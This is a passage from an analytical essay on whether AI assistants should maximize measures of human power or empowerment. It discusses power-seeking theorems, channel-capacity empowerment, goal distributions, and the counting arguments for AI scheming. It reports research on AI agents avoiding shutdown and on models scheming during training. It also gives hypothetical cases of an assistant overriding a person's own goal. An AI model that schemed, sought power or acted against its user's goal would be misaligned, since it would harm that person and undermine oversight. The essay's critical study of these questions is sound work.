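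Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds a similar unsupported step in how people use the theorems. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are much weaker than the claim that agents would permanently take power from humanity. Thorstad, like most people, wants to be paid every month, but very few people seek total control over humanity, partly because they would expect to fail and partly because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

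Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about who designs the agent. They show at most what would happen if its goals were chosen without any judgement, but people who build AI systems do use some judgement. An argument about helping humans has a similar problem, because human goals aren't drawn at random either.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to Gallow and Thorstad and is more sympathetic than either to the idea of convergence. Turner and colleagues assumed an agent that adds up discounted rewards step by step. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which the agent makes choices and meets chance events until it reaches a final outcome. The agent can value those outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney treats every reshuffling of values among the outcomes as equally likely, which is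 the same equal counting that Turner and colleagues used.

Tarsney concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that no measure of power that is useful in this general way can rank every pair of options. In many situations, someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't say which option would give it more power. The ranking is more informative when one option offers absolute or near-absolute power.

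This result is awkward for a goal-agnostic assistant, because few of the choices people face come close to absolute power. Suppose the assistant must choose between putting Nadia forward for the ship and for the museum. The ship would give her money but take her away from home for eight months of the year, while the museum would leave her evenings free in a city she knows. Each job makes some goals easier and others harder, and neither contains a copy of the other's futures. The assistant could calculate each job's POWER only after someone had chosen a goal distribution, and a different distribution could reverse the order.

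### Choosing for somebody else

The theorems concern an agent that acts for itself, whereas the argument for raising human power depends on a person benefiting from another agent's actions. This difference removes one difficulty. If an assistant could make Gallow a billionaire overnight, Gallow would not have to spend years on it or risk failing, which are two of the main reasons against trying. The remaining drawback would be whatever the assistant gave up on Gallow's behalf.

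But the change also takes the argument beyond what anyone has proved. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why an agent that seeks POWER tends to reduce the power of others. Their theorems also don't cover how one agent could increase another's power. They mention simulations in which an AI system that raised a person's empowerment behaved helpfully, but those used the information-theoretic measure, and simulations don't prove a general result as a theorem does.

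A further difficulty is that POWER averages the best result attainable for each goal. An agent that chooses for itself and chooses perfectly gets that result, but a person may do much worse. Turner and colleagues point out in an appendix that you have a policy for buying the winning lottery ticket, since some sequence of movements would lead you to pick it out. POWER counts that policy, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

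In their more formal example, one path leads to two places where the agent can stay for good, both easy to find. A second path leads to three such places, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an enormous number, and almost every other action leads to the third. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a perfect chooser averages 2/3 on the first path and 3/4 on the second, so the second has more POWER. A chooser who will never find the two hidden places averages 2/3 on the first path and only 1/2 on the second. An assistant that assumed perfect choice would send Nadia down the second path, where she would do worse on average.

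Turner and Tadepalli describe a real program in the same position. DQN, an early deep-learning system that played Atari games, never picked up the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewards for swords or torches in the other rooms would not have changed what it learned, because it never got far enough to collect any.

Turner and colleagues' remedy is to replace the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually follow. POWER then becomes an average of what this particular agent would achieve across those goals. An assistant could use the revised measure for Nadia without asking which goal is hers, but it would need to know a great deal about her to predict how she would pursue each goal she might have, including where she would go wrong.

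Under the revised measure, the assistant could also help Nadia by giving her information. On the second path, her power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 if the assistant tells her where the two hidden places are, even though this gives her no new options.

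## Does measured control over the world bring people what they want?

An assistant that sets out to raise Nadia's power needs a number to maximize. POWER is hard to compute because it requires finding the best policy for every possible goal, so several research groups have used measures of control that don't involve goals. The argument for raising human power supports maximizing one of these measures only if raising it also makes her goals easier to reach.

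### Control in bits

Empowerment, the best known of these measures, is a channel capacity, a quantity from the theory of communication. A channel takes a signal from a sender and delivers a possibly garbled version to a receiver, and its capacity is the most information it can carry. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treat an agent's actions as the signal and the agent's later sensor reading as what arrives. With A for the actions and S for the later reading:

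empowerment = max *I*(A; S), over all ways of choosing A.

*I*(A; S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits someone would learn about A by seeing S. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose Nadia has two buttons, and each reliably opens a different door. Anyone who sees which door is open can tell which button she pressed, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If each button opens the wrong door one time in ten, her empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If both buttons open the same door, it is zero.

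When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent on a grid that can step in four directions or stay put. It can reach five squares in one move (an empowerment of 2.3 bits), 13 in two (3.7 bits) and 61 in five (5.9 bits).

They then add a box. If the box is fixed, it blocks some routes, so an agent close to it has slightly less empowerment. If the agent can push the box, its five-move empowerment rises to as much as 7.8 bits, because it now controls the box's position as well as its own, though it can reach no more squares than before. The measure counts these extra bits even if the agent doesn't care where the box is and so has no use for them.

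This version measures control over what the agent senses, which leaves a loophole. Cannell notes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that a mirror would score well, as would a command that repeats whatever the agent types. Later researchers mostly measured control over the state of the world instead. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) does this for whole strategies, and defines empowerment as the most bits of information that a choice of strategy can send into the future.

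### What people do with their control

Channel capacity describes what someone could do in principle, and it is hard to calculate in a complicated world. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proposed a version that an assistant can estimate by watching a person act. Their effective empowerment is the information that a person's actions carry into the future when the person behaves as they actually do:

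E = the average of Σ γᵗ *I*(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ).

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the state they are in, and s⁺ is a state at some random later time, typically further off when the discount factor γ is closer to 1. The sum runs over all future steps, so the assistant has a reason to help the person get into positions where their actions will matter later as well as now. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), the appeal is that such an assistant should help people reach as many future states as possible without having to work out which ones they want.

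The channel capacity of Nadia's two reliable doors is 1 bit however she uses them, but her effective empowerment depends on how often she chooses each one. It is 1 bit if she uses both equally often, 0.47 bits if she goes left nine times out of ten, and zero if she always goes left, even though she gets what she wants every time. A person with one settled goal and no hesitation can therefore have zero effective empowerment. The measure makes more sense as an average over many people, or over many things one person might want.

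*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this feature in an assistant that completes text. If the next few words are predictable, a person would gain little effective empowerment by writing them, so the assistant fills them in and leaves the less predictable choices to the person.

### A theorem about average reward

Myers and colleagues also asked when raising effective empowerment helps people get what they want. Their answer, Theorem 3.1, is to their knowledge the first formal link between the two. For γ close enough to 1, it states that

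√E ≤ (β/e) × J.

J is the reward a person collects, averaged over all the reward functions they might have, and e is about 2.718. The person is noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward they can expect after that action. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is very large, they almost always choose the best action.

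The first of the theorem's two assumptions is about how goals are distributed. Each goal is a way of dividing 100 points among the n possible states of the world, and every division is equally likely. Formally, D lists the fraction of the points each state gets, and it is uniform over the simplex, the set of all lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The reward function is R = (1 − γ)(D − 1/n), so a state's reward is positive if it gets more than an equal share. (The printed equation subtracts 1/n in a different place, which would make the average reward negative instead of zero, as stated in the text.) The next section covers whether human goals resemble this distribution.

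The second assumption, ergodicity, is that every state stays within reach, written as P(s⁺ = s | s₀) > 0 for every state s, where s₀ is the starting state. Taken literally, the formula means only that every state can be reached from the start. But the proof uses it to conclude that the distant future doesn't depend on where the person is now, and that requires a world in which nobody can lose anything for good.

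The first step of the proof shows that effective empowerment is at most the information that a person's actions carry about their goal. In a world where nothing is permanent, the direct effects of one action eventually fade. The action can then be informative about a very distant state only as a clue to the person's goal, which continues to shape where they spend their time. The second step shows that this information is limited by how much reward the person can gain. A noisily rational person acts differently for different goals only if the choice affects their reward. If it has little effect, their actions look random whatever they want. So if their actions reveal a lot about their goals, they must be able to gain a lot of reward.

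Myers and colleagues scale rewards so that J lies between 0 and 1, and measure information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose β is 2 and an assistant raises effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.16 nats. Taken at face value, the theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27 before the change and at least 0.54 after it.

These figures are lower bounds, so the actual average could have fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 while the bound doubled. The bound also covers only an average over goals, not Nadia's own. And the assumption of ergodicity rules out the losses, such as death, that make people want to keep their options open.

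The bound itself also fails in a simple example. Suppose the world consists of two towns, and at each step Nadia chooses which one to be in next. Both assumptions hold. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.99. Since her total future reward is at most 1, one step in the better town gains her at most 0.01, so she picks the town she prefers at most 50.25 per cent of the time. Her average reward is only about 0.0008. But her choices still decide where she goes, so her effective empowerment is about 0.005 nats. According to the theorem, the square root of her effective empowerment should be no more than 0.0003, but it is 0.07.

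Lengthening the horizon makes the mismatch worse. The proof compares the two sides in the limit as γ approaches 1, where both are zero in this example, but an inequality that holds in the limit need not hold for long, finite horizons. The inequality does hold if β grows with the horizon, so that Nadia keeps choosing well, but the guaranteed reward, (e/β)√E, then shrinks towards zero. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a large gain in effective empowerment to bring a large gain in reward.

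### The encryption box

A commenter under Cannell's essay described a disastrous way to maximize channel capacity. An AI system forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions, and the encrypted stream determines the fate of the universe. Encryption loses no information, because different inputs always produce different outputs. Measured by channel capacity, the person has enormous control, but they are very unlikely to get a universe they like.

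Nadia has a panel of eight blank buttons, each of which takes her to a different town. She doesn't know which button leads where and can press only once, so her chance of reaching the town she wants is one in eight. The channel capacity from her choice of button to the town she reaches is 3 bits, the same as if the buttons had labels, because the formula doesn't include what she knows.

Switching to effective empowerment doesn't help. Nadia presses a button at random, and the button still determines where she goes, so her action carries 3 bits. Theorem 3.1 doesn't exclude this case either, because it assumes a person whose choices depend on what each action would actually bring about, and Nadia can't know that.

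The commenter concluded that under most one-to-one mappings from a person's actions to states of the world, the person is not deciding the future according to their values. The commenter also concluded that people may want less control than the box gives them, and might, for example, prefer to be unable to "destroy the sun with a typo".

Cannell had already raised a related worry in the essay. You could take control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency right now by typing some fairly short sequence of characters. Simple channel capacity counts that money as already yours, much as POWER counts you as able to pick the winning lottery ticket. Cannell suggests counting only the states that an agent could realistically reach with its limited ability to compute, and expects any powerful AI system to need such a correction for its own planning. The correction might also deal with the box, if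 the assistant had an accurate model of what the person knows. But it would replace channel capacity with a different measure, and the argument would then have to be made for that measure.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves two results that make the objection precise. In the first, a robot chooses between two settings for a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One setting gives the person seven switches but blocks all four goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, which gives a channel capacity of 9 bits. The other setting freezes the switches but lets the person go straight to any goal at any step, or to none, so there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot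 that maximizes channel capacity therefore chooses the switches, and the person can't achieve any of the four goals. With more switches or more steps, the gap in capacity between the two settings can grow without limit.

Effective empowerment gives the right result in this case. A person pursuing one of the four goals has no reason to touch the switches, so their actions carry no information under the first setting but a lot under the second.

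But the second result shows another way that a measure based on what people actually do can fail. Suppose a panel has one button for each of two goals, and each button works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing useful. If the wires behind the buttons are swapped and the person still trusts the labels, their chance of success falls from 90 per cent to zero. Yet an observer who knows about the swap can infer the person's goal from the outcome as well as before, learning 0.9 bits in both cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no measure of how well outcomes reveal people's goals can guarantee that people achieve them. Only the converse holds, in that if people can reliably achieve many different goals, their actions must carry a good deal of information.

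These are constructed examples, and the measures agree better in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, and ranked the states by each measure. On average, the state that revealed most about the person's goal ranked above 98 per cent of the others for channel capacity, though the two measures picked the same best state only 58 per cent of the time. However, the simulations left out both of the problems that the two results describe, because every outcome was a possible goal and the person always knew which action was most likely to lead to it.

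### A measure that counts goals

Heitzig and Potham avoid the box by building possible goals into the measure. For each possible goal g, they take C(g), the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried, reduced somewhat if achieving it would take a long time. They raise each of these numbers to a power ζ (zeta), add them up and take the logarithm:

individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

If someone can achieve any one of k goals for certain, their power is log₂ k bits, the same as the channel capacity. Nadia's possible goals are the eight towns, so she scores 3 bits with eight labelled buttons. With eight blank buttons, C(g) is 1/8 for each town. If ζ is 2, the sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, and her score is log₂(1/8) = −3 bits. Her score is six bits lower with the blank buttons, although the channel capacity is 3 bits for both panels.

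The exponent ζ makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham think that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, and they show that this preference for reliability requires ζ to be greater than 1. They favour ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scores symmetric. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs then scores log₂ k, and a person who must leave it entirely to chance scores −log₂ k.

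Because the measure favours reliability, it can rise while a person's average chance of achieving her goals falls. Suppose Nadia has two possible goals and a 50 per cent chance of achieving whichever one she tries for. The sum of the squared chances is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If an assistant raises the first chance to 80 per cent and cuts the second to zero, the sum rises to 0.64. Her measured power has gone up, but her average chance across the two goals has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, and if she wanted the second goal, she can no longer achieve it.

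Heitzig and Potham also work out how their measure relates to channel capacity when a person makes a single choice and each outcome counts as one possible goal. If the person chooses perfectly and ζ is 1, individual power is at least as large as the channel capacity. With the two doors that open wrongly one time in ten, for example, it is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, compared with a capacity of 0.53. For larger values of ζ, individual power is at least as large as a version of capacity that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable outcomes:

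max [*I*(A; S) − (ζ − 1) *H*(S | A)], over all ways of choosing A,

where *H*(S | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. Neither relation holds for a person who makes mistakes or doesn't know what their actions do, because individual power then falls and channel capacity doesn't. The blank buttons are an extreme case.

This sensitivity to mistakes affects how many options an assistant should offer. A robot that maximized channel capacity would offer as many as it could. Suppose instead that it maximizes individual power for a noisily rational person, and that each of k options fulfils a different goal. The person picks the option they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), and Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is roughly

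k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

If β and ζ are both 2, this is 6.4, so the robot would offer about six. The table shows the results for menus of other sizes.

| Options | Chance of picking the one she wants | Individual power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

The same concern for mistakes would lead the robot to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and the robot's best policy is to check once before obeying. The robot would also have a reason to make binding commitments about how it will respond to each command, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. A robot that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation or make such commitments.

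So this measure is a better target for an assistant than either version of empowerment. But a person can end up worse off when their measured power rises. If the option Nadia wants was already on a menu of two, expanding the menu to six cuts her chance of picking it from 88 to 60 per cent.

The best number of options also depends heavily on β and ζ. If Nadia makes fewer mistakes, so that β is 3, the robot should offer her about 19 options. If β stays at 2 but the designer sets ζ to 1.5, it should offer about 13. The claim that power helps with most goals doesn't determine either parameter or which goals belong on the list. An option that serves no goal on the list counts only as one more thing for Nadia to pick by mistake.

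## Do the goals being counted resemble human goals?

Whether power helps "most goals", or helps goals on average, depends on which goals are counted and how much weight each one gets. The first main reply to the argument for raising human power is that almost all the goals counted in the theorems and measures described so far can be goals that no human has. In that case, the fact that power helps most of them is weak evidence about people.

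### How the lists are made

Turner and colleagues assign each state a random reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. They call this the maximum-entropy distribution, which roughly means it makes the fewest assumptions. Each reward is drawn independently, so knowing the reward for one state doesn't help predict the reward for a nearly identical one.

Two states might differ only in the position of one pebble on a beach Nadia will never visit. Almost any goal she could have would treat them alike, but a random goal gives them rewards within a hundredth of each other only about 2 per cent of the time. With a hundred separate pairs like this, the chance that a random goal gives such close rewards in every pair is less than one in 10¹⁷⁰. Practically every goal being counted therefore depends heavily on the positions of pebbles.

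Random goals also give almost no weight to the things that matter most to people. Suppose the world has a million states, and Nadia's sister is alive in half of them. A random goal gives an average reward of about 0.5 both to those states and to the states in which her sister is dead, and the two averages usually differ by less than 0.001. Rewards vary a great deal between individual states, but the differences cancel out over large groups.

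Theorem 3.1 in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that each goal divides 100 points at random among the states, and this distribution of goals has the same feature. If there are a million states and the sister is alive in half of them, a typical goal assigns that half a total of 50 points, give or take 0.05 points.

The paper offers three readings of this distribution: uncertainty about one person's aims, a set of skills a person might try out, or a population of people with different aims. The skills reading is somewhat plausible, since a baby learning to move probably gains from practising all sorts of positions. Anyone can check the population reading, and it is false, because it implies that almost no one cares much whether their sister lives.

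The theorems about most goals can start from a human goal, but they count every reshuffled version of it equally, and reshuffling soon removes what made the goal human. Suppose four yes-or-no facts describe the world: whether Nadia's sister is well, whether it is raining, whether the car outside is blue and whether a certain door is open. This gives 16 possible states, and her sister is well in eight of them. If Nadia's goal is for her sister to be well, the orbit, which is the set of all reshuffled versions of that goal, contains all 12,870 ways of picking eight states out of 16.

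Only eight of those versions depend on a single fact. They include Nadia's goal and its opposite, that her sister should be ill. All the other versions combine two or more facts, such as wanting her sister to be well if the car is blue and ill if it isn't. With a fifth fact, the orbit grows to about 600 million versions, and only ten of them depend on a single fact.

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states and give every goal on the designer's list the same weight. They don't require the designer to list every possible set, but doing so for a world of 16 states would produce 65,536 goals, nearly all of them similar mixtures of states. In an appendix they acknowledge that a list can distort the result because "some goals are individuated in much more variations than others".

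### Sand and family life

An example with invented numbers shows how large this distortion can be. An assistant must choose between two plans for Nadia. Plan A lets her make any of 1,000 arrangements of sand in a tray, but leaves her only one kind of family life. Plan B leaves her ten arrangements of sand and ten kinds of family life, such as living near her parents or having children of her own.

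If each arrangement and each way of life counts as one goal, and Nadia can achieve any of them for certain, plan A offers 1,001 goals and plan B offers 20. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, her power is about 10 bits (log₂ 1,001) under plan A and about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) under plan B, so the assistant chooses plan A, the sand.

Suppose the designer describes the sand less finely and distinguishes only five patterns, such as flat, heaped and ridged. Plan A now offers at most six goals, or 2.6 bits. Plan B offers at least 11, or 3.5 bits, because its ten arrangements show at least one pattern and it still allows all ten ways of family life. The assistant switches to plan B, although nothing about Nadia or the sand has changed. Plan B scores higher whenever the description distinguishes fewer than ten patterns.

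Voting has the same problem. If every combination of sand and family life counts as a separate outcome with its own random reward, plan A has 1,000 outcomes and plan B has 100, so plan A contains the best outcome for ten random goals out of eleven. But suppose Nadia doesn't care about sand, and her favourite is equally likely to be any of eleven kinds of family life, one available under plan A and ten under plan B. Plan B would contain her favourite ten times out of eleven.

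Trivial options outnumber important ones outside invented examples too. A person can lay out 100 coins on a table, each heads or tails, in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, which is 100 bits of control. A free choice among a million careers is only about 20 bits. Turner and colleagues use a robot that can move among three similar rooms to illustrate the regularity that lets their theorems apply. If someone locks the robot in one room, the best spot becomes unreachable under two thirds of the reshuffled goals. A person who only wanted a desk would lose nothing if each room had one.

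Choosing the finest possible description wouldn't help, because sand and coins would then dominate the count even more. As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating each possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. But the designer still has to decide what counts as a different state, and splitting or merging states changes the count just as it did with the sand. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the model's level of detail is another possible source of error.

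This is an old problem in the theory of probability. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities are equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921 that the resulting probabilities depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red, and give red a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get one half too, which is impossible because the three add up to more than one. Similarly, "Nadia wants something to do with sand" can be counted as one possibility or divided into a thousand.

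Turner and colleagues can largely avoid this problem because they count versions of a goal without claiming that a person is equally likely to hold each one. The argument for a goal-agnostic assistant depends on such a claim, because it uses the share of goals that benefit as the probability that a particular person benefits.

### What people say they want

Counting goals can't show which ones people have, so the alternative is to ask them. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Money is a good test because it is the standard example of something that helps with almost any goal.

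Respondents could choose amounts of money from $10,000 to $100 billion. The largest amount would have made someone the richest person in the world at the time. Bain writes in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that respondents were to ignore any practical difficulty in getting the money. Fewer than a quarter chose $100 billion. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less.

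Random goals would give a very different result. $100 billion is 10,000 times $10 million. If the number of outcomes a person could bring about rose in proportion to their money, then for 9,999 in 10,000 random goals, the best outcome would be one that $10 million couldn't buy.

The survey doesn't show that extra money would harm people, since someone whose ideal life costs $10 million could leave any money beyond that in the bank. But the extra money would add nothing to the life they described, so it would be a mistake for an assistant to give up anything they cared about to get it. The survey also gives no reason not to help people who are far from their ideal, and $10 million is far more than most people will ever have. Answers about an imaginary life may also be unreliable.

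People also differ in how much they want. Depending on the country, between 8 and 39 per cent of respondents wanted as much money as they could get. Those who did tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were also more common in countries that were more collectivist and more accepting of differences in power, although Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China, such a country, had few of them. A distribution of goals that suited one country could therefore be badly wrong for another.

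Some economists replied that there was already better evidence that wants are unlimited. The economist Richard Easterlin and colleagues had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten desirable goods they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that wants rise as fast as incomes, so that people always want about two more goods than they have. But Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, went back to the full data on 11,865 people and found that people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants, and a substantial share had none.

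Reviewers fairly objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want, and the objection applies equally to Easterlin's analysis. It applies less to another question in the same surveys, whether people wanted a lot of money, since money can buy things that aren't on the list. Only about half said yes. That share also rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so a list of goals can go out of date even within one country.

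Money is only one form of power. Psychologists have also studied why people want power. In nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, they distinguished influence over others from autonomy, meaning freedom from others' influence. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, while experiencing it as influence made no such difference. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied the desire for power. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, call influence social power and autonomy personal power, and examine how closely the two are related.

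Measures that count reachable states don't make this distinction. If Nadia could decide separately whether each of ten colleagues works on Saturday, she would control ten more yes-or-no facts, and her empowerment would rise by 10 bits. Cannell accepts in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that when several agents interact, much of an agent's control over the future "flows through other agents", and concludes that a drive for status and influence follows naturally from empowerment. Many people probably wouldn't want an assistant to get them that kind of control.

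But people can benefit from power without wanting it. Nadia might have no wish for influence and still find it useful when she needs a day off. The same distinction applies to autonomy, which many studies have linked to well-being. Van Assche (2018) notes that relatively few of them had examined whether the link depends on how much a person wants or values autonomy.

### Where human goals agree

Human goals agree with one another more than random goals do in some respects, which helps the case for an assistant that raises human power. People have similar bodies, so they need food, sleep and safety, and they need reasonable health for nearly anything else they want to do. Most people also want these things for their own sake.

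Suppose one medical treatment would leave Nadia healthy, with three ways to spend her life, and a second would leave her in constant pain, with six. If each of the nine possible lives has a random reward, the best one comes with the second treatment two times in three. Nearly everyone would choose the first. A list of human goals would therefore give a much larger majority than a random list, and that majority would favor the first treatment instead of the second.

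This agreement comes from facts about human beings. It can't come from reshuffling, which swaps the rewards of healthy and painful states as freely as any others. A defender of the assistant can use those facts about human beings without knowing anything about Nadia in particular, but must then give up the claim that the case for power holds whatever goals people have. The facts also support some kinds of power more than others. They are a strong reason to protect someone's health, but they are little help in judging whether a person who already has $10 million needs more.

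### Does uncertainty call for random goals?

In the discussion under the essay, Cannell argues that values drift, which would be a reason to use something like random goals even though people don't have them now. If errors in forecasting values compound for long enough, the correct forecast is a maximum-entropy distribution over utility functions. The fact that nobody cares about pebbles today is then no objection, because nobody can say what people will care about later.

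Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, and the maximum-entropy distribution is the most uncertain one that fits what you know. Suppose there are 1,000 possible favourite outcomes, and the assistant knows that 99 per cent of people favour one of the same ten. The maximum-entropy distribution then gives each of the ten a 9.9 per cent chance, and each of the other 990 about 0.001 per cent. Giving every outcome 0.1 per cent would ignore the evidence. Similarly, someone can be very unsure which human values Nadia will have in 30 years without treating every possible reward function as equally likely.

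Drift might eventually make that evidence worthless, but this depends on what replaces the old values. Suppose each generation replaces 1 per cent of its values, chosen at random. After 100 generations, about 63 per cent of the original values will be gone. The forecast moves towards the random list if the replacements come from among all possible reward functions, but it stays within the human list, however long the process runs, if they are other human values. Similarly, nobody can predict the vocabulary of English in 3,000 years, but if anyone still speaks it, it will presumably be a language small children can learn, not a random string of sounds.

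One commenter under the essay worried that an assistant devoted to empowerment would erase the differences between people's values. The commenter compared changing values to water running downhill, where too many rivers lead to the same ocean and "being in the ocean means forgetting where you started". Cannell replied that the future branches and diverges, more like a growing tree or water flowing away from the ocean. The tree comparison doesn't support a maximum-entropy forecast either, because a tree's branches keep spreading as it grows but all start from one trunk and never fill the whole sky.

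Cannell has much longer periods in mind than 30 years. The essay opens with the question of what the reader would like to become in a thousand or a million years of experience, and Cannell expects people to leave their biological bodies behind. The maximum-entropy forecast is most plausible here, because the shared needs that keep human goals similar might disappear along with those bodies. But Cannell also predicts that minds running on computers will compete for resources, and that the competition will push their values towards empowerment. In that case their values would converge on one kind of goal instead of spreading out. An assistant might then be right to give them power, but only because it had correctly predicted what they would want.

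Maximum entropy also doesn't solve the problem of description, because someone has to choose the list of possible goals before the calculation can begin. If the assistant spreads its uncertainty evenly over 1,000 arrangements of sand and ten ways of family life, goals about sand get 99 per cent of the weight. If it distinguishes only five arrangements of sand, they get a third.

### The same dispute about the goals of AI systems

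Researchers have debated the same kind of inference in discussing whether AI systems will scheme, that is, behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals later. Some argue that training will probably produce a schemer, because many goals could give a system a reason to scheme and comparatively few could not. The online post *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, then "absent any strong reason to expect Ys", an X is much more likely.

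The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that the case for scheming fails if the principle of indifference is invalid. Critics have also pointed out that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that trained neural networks will nearly always fail on new examples, since a network can match its training examples and fail on new ones in far more ways than it can succeed on both. In practice, trained networks often do well on new examples because training doesn't pick networks at random. Alexander Turner, whose theorems count reshuffled goals, concludes in a post written as turntrout that the prominent counting arguments for scheming provide almost no evidence.

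The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set out the counting argument in detail, defends a more cautious use of it. He thinks a count might be enough to worry someone who knows nothing about which goals training favours. He also thinks critics who have evidence that training works against schemers should argue from that evidence directly.

Belrose and Carlsmith therefore disagree mainly about how much weight to give a count when there is no other evidence. But there is other evidence about human goals. Billions of people have had them, and most of what they wanted involved other people, comfort, work, status or faith. This is a strong reason to expect Ys, so even Carlsmith's cautious version gives little support to treating a random goal as a stand-in for Nadia's.

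Belrose thinks the most plausible way to rescue a counting argument is the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted principle of indifference, which spreads probability evenly only over the most basic facts, the ones that explain the others. Belrose doubts that this can save the argument about scheming, because doing so would also require an AI system's goals to be real and distinct things inside it. For human goals, the explanatory facts would include people's bodies, parents, friends and languages. Someone could be completely unsure about all of these in Nadia's case and still have good reason to think she cares more about her sister than about pebbles.

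## How far can the average over goals differ from the goal a person has?

The second main reply to the argument for raising human power is that an assistant can ruin Nadia's chance of getting what she wants while raising her average chance over the goals she might have. This can happen even if the designer gets the goal distribution right, so that the assistant has an accurate list of what someone like her might want and how likely each goal is.

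Say Nadia has one year left of a midwifery course. Her assistant's list contains ten things she might want to be doing in three years' time, all equally likely, and working as a midwife is one of them. At present she would have a 90 per cent chance of becoming a midwife if she wanted to, and a 50 per cent chance of each of the other nine, such as running a café or living abroad. The assistant could withdraw her from the course, which would free £9,000 and four evenings a week. Her chance of each of the other nine would then rise to 90 per cent, and her chance of becoming a midwife would fall to 10 per cent. The averages are:

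before: (0.9 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.54

after: (0.1 + 9 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.82.

An assistant that maximizes the average withdraws her. If she wants to be a midwife, this removes most of her chance of becoming one, even if the assistant's list, weights and arithmetic contain no errors. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this kind of conflict with a person's own goal as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment.

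### What an average guarantees

A high average does guarantee something about each goal. Let *p* be the weight of Nadia's actual goal, *c* her chance of achieving it, and *r* her average chance across all the other goals. The overall average is

*m* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Since *r* can't be more than 1, *m* is at most *pc* + (1 − *p*), and so

*c* ≥ (*m* − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

With ten equally likely goals, *p* is 0.1, and an average of 0.95 guarantees her at least a 50 per cent chance. An average of 0.82 guarantees her nothing, because the formula gives a minimum of −0.8 and a chance can't be below zero anyway. The average must exceed 0.9 to guarantee her any chance above zero. With 100 equally likely goals, it must exceed 0.99.

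So the guarantee is weaker when the assistant considers a wide list of goals, as a goal-agnostic assistant is meant to, and stronger when it has information about what Nadia wants. If it had reason to give midwifery a weight of one half, an average of 0.82 would guarantee her at least a 64 per cent chance.

The formula also limits only where her chance ends up, not how far it has fallen. Even with an average of 0.95, her chance could have fallen from 90 per cent to 50.

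An average limits how many goals can do badly, but it doesn't show which ones. If goals with a chance of *t* or less have a share *q* of the total weight, then *q* is at most (1 − *m*)/(1 − *t*). When the average *m* is 0.82, at most two of the ten goals can have a chance of 10 per cent or less, but hers may be one of them.

The gap between the average and her own goal is small when an action affects all the goals alike. If the assistant spots an illness that would have halved her chance of reaching each of the ten goals, treating it helps her whichever goal she has. The gap is large when the assistant improves her chances at some goals by taking time or money away from another, as it did with the course.

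### The average and the majority

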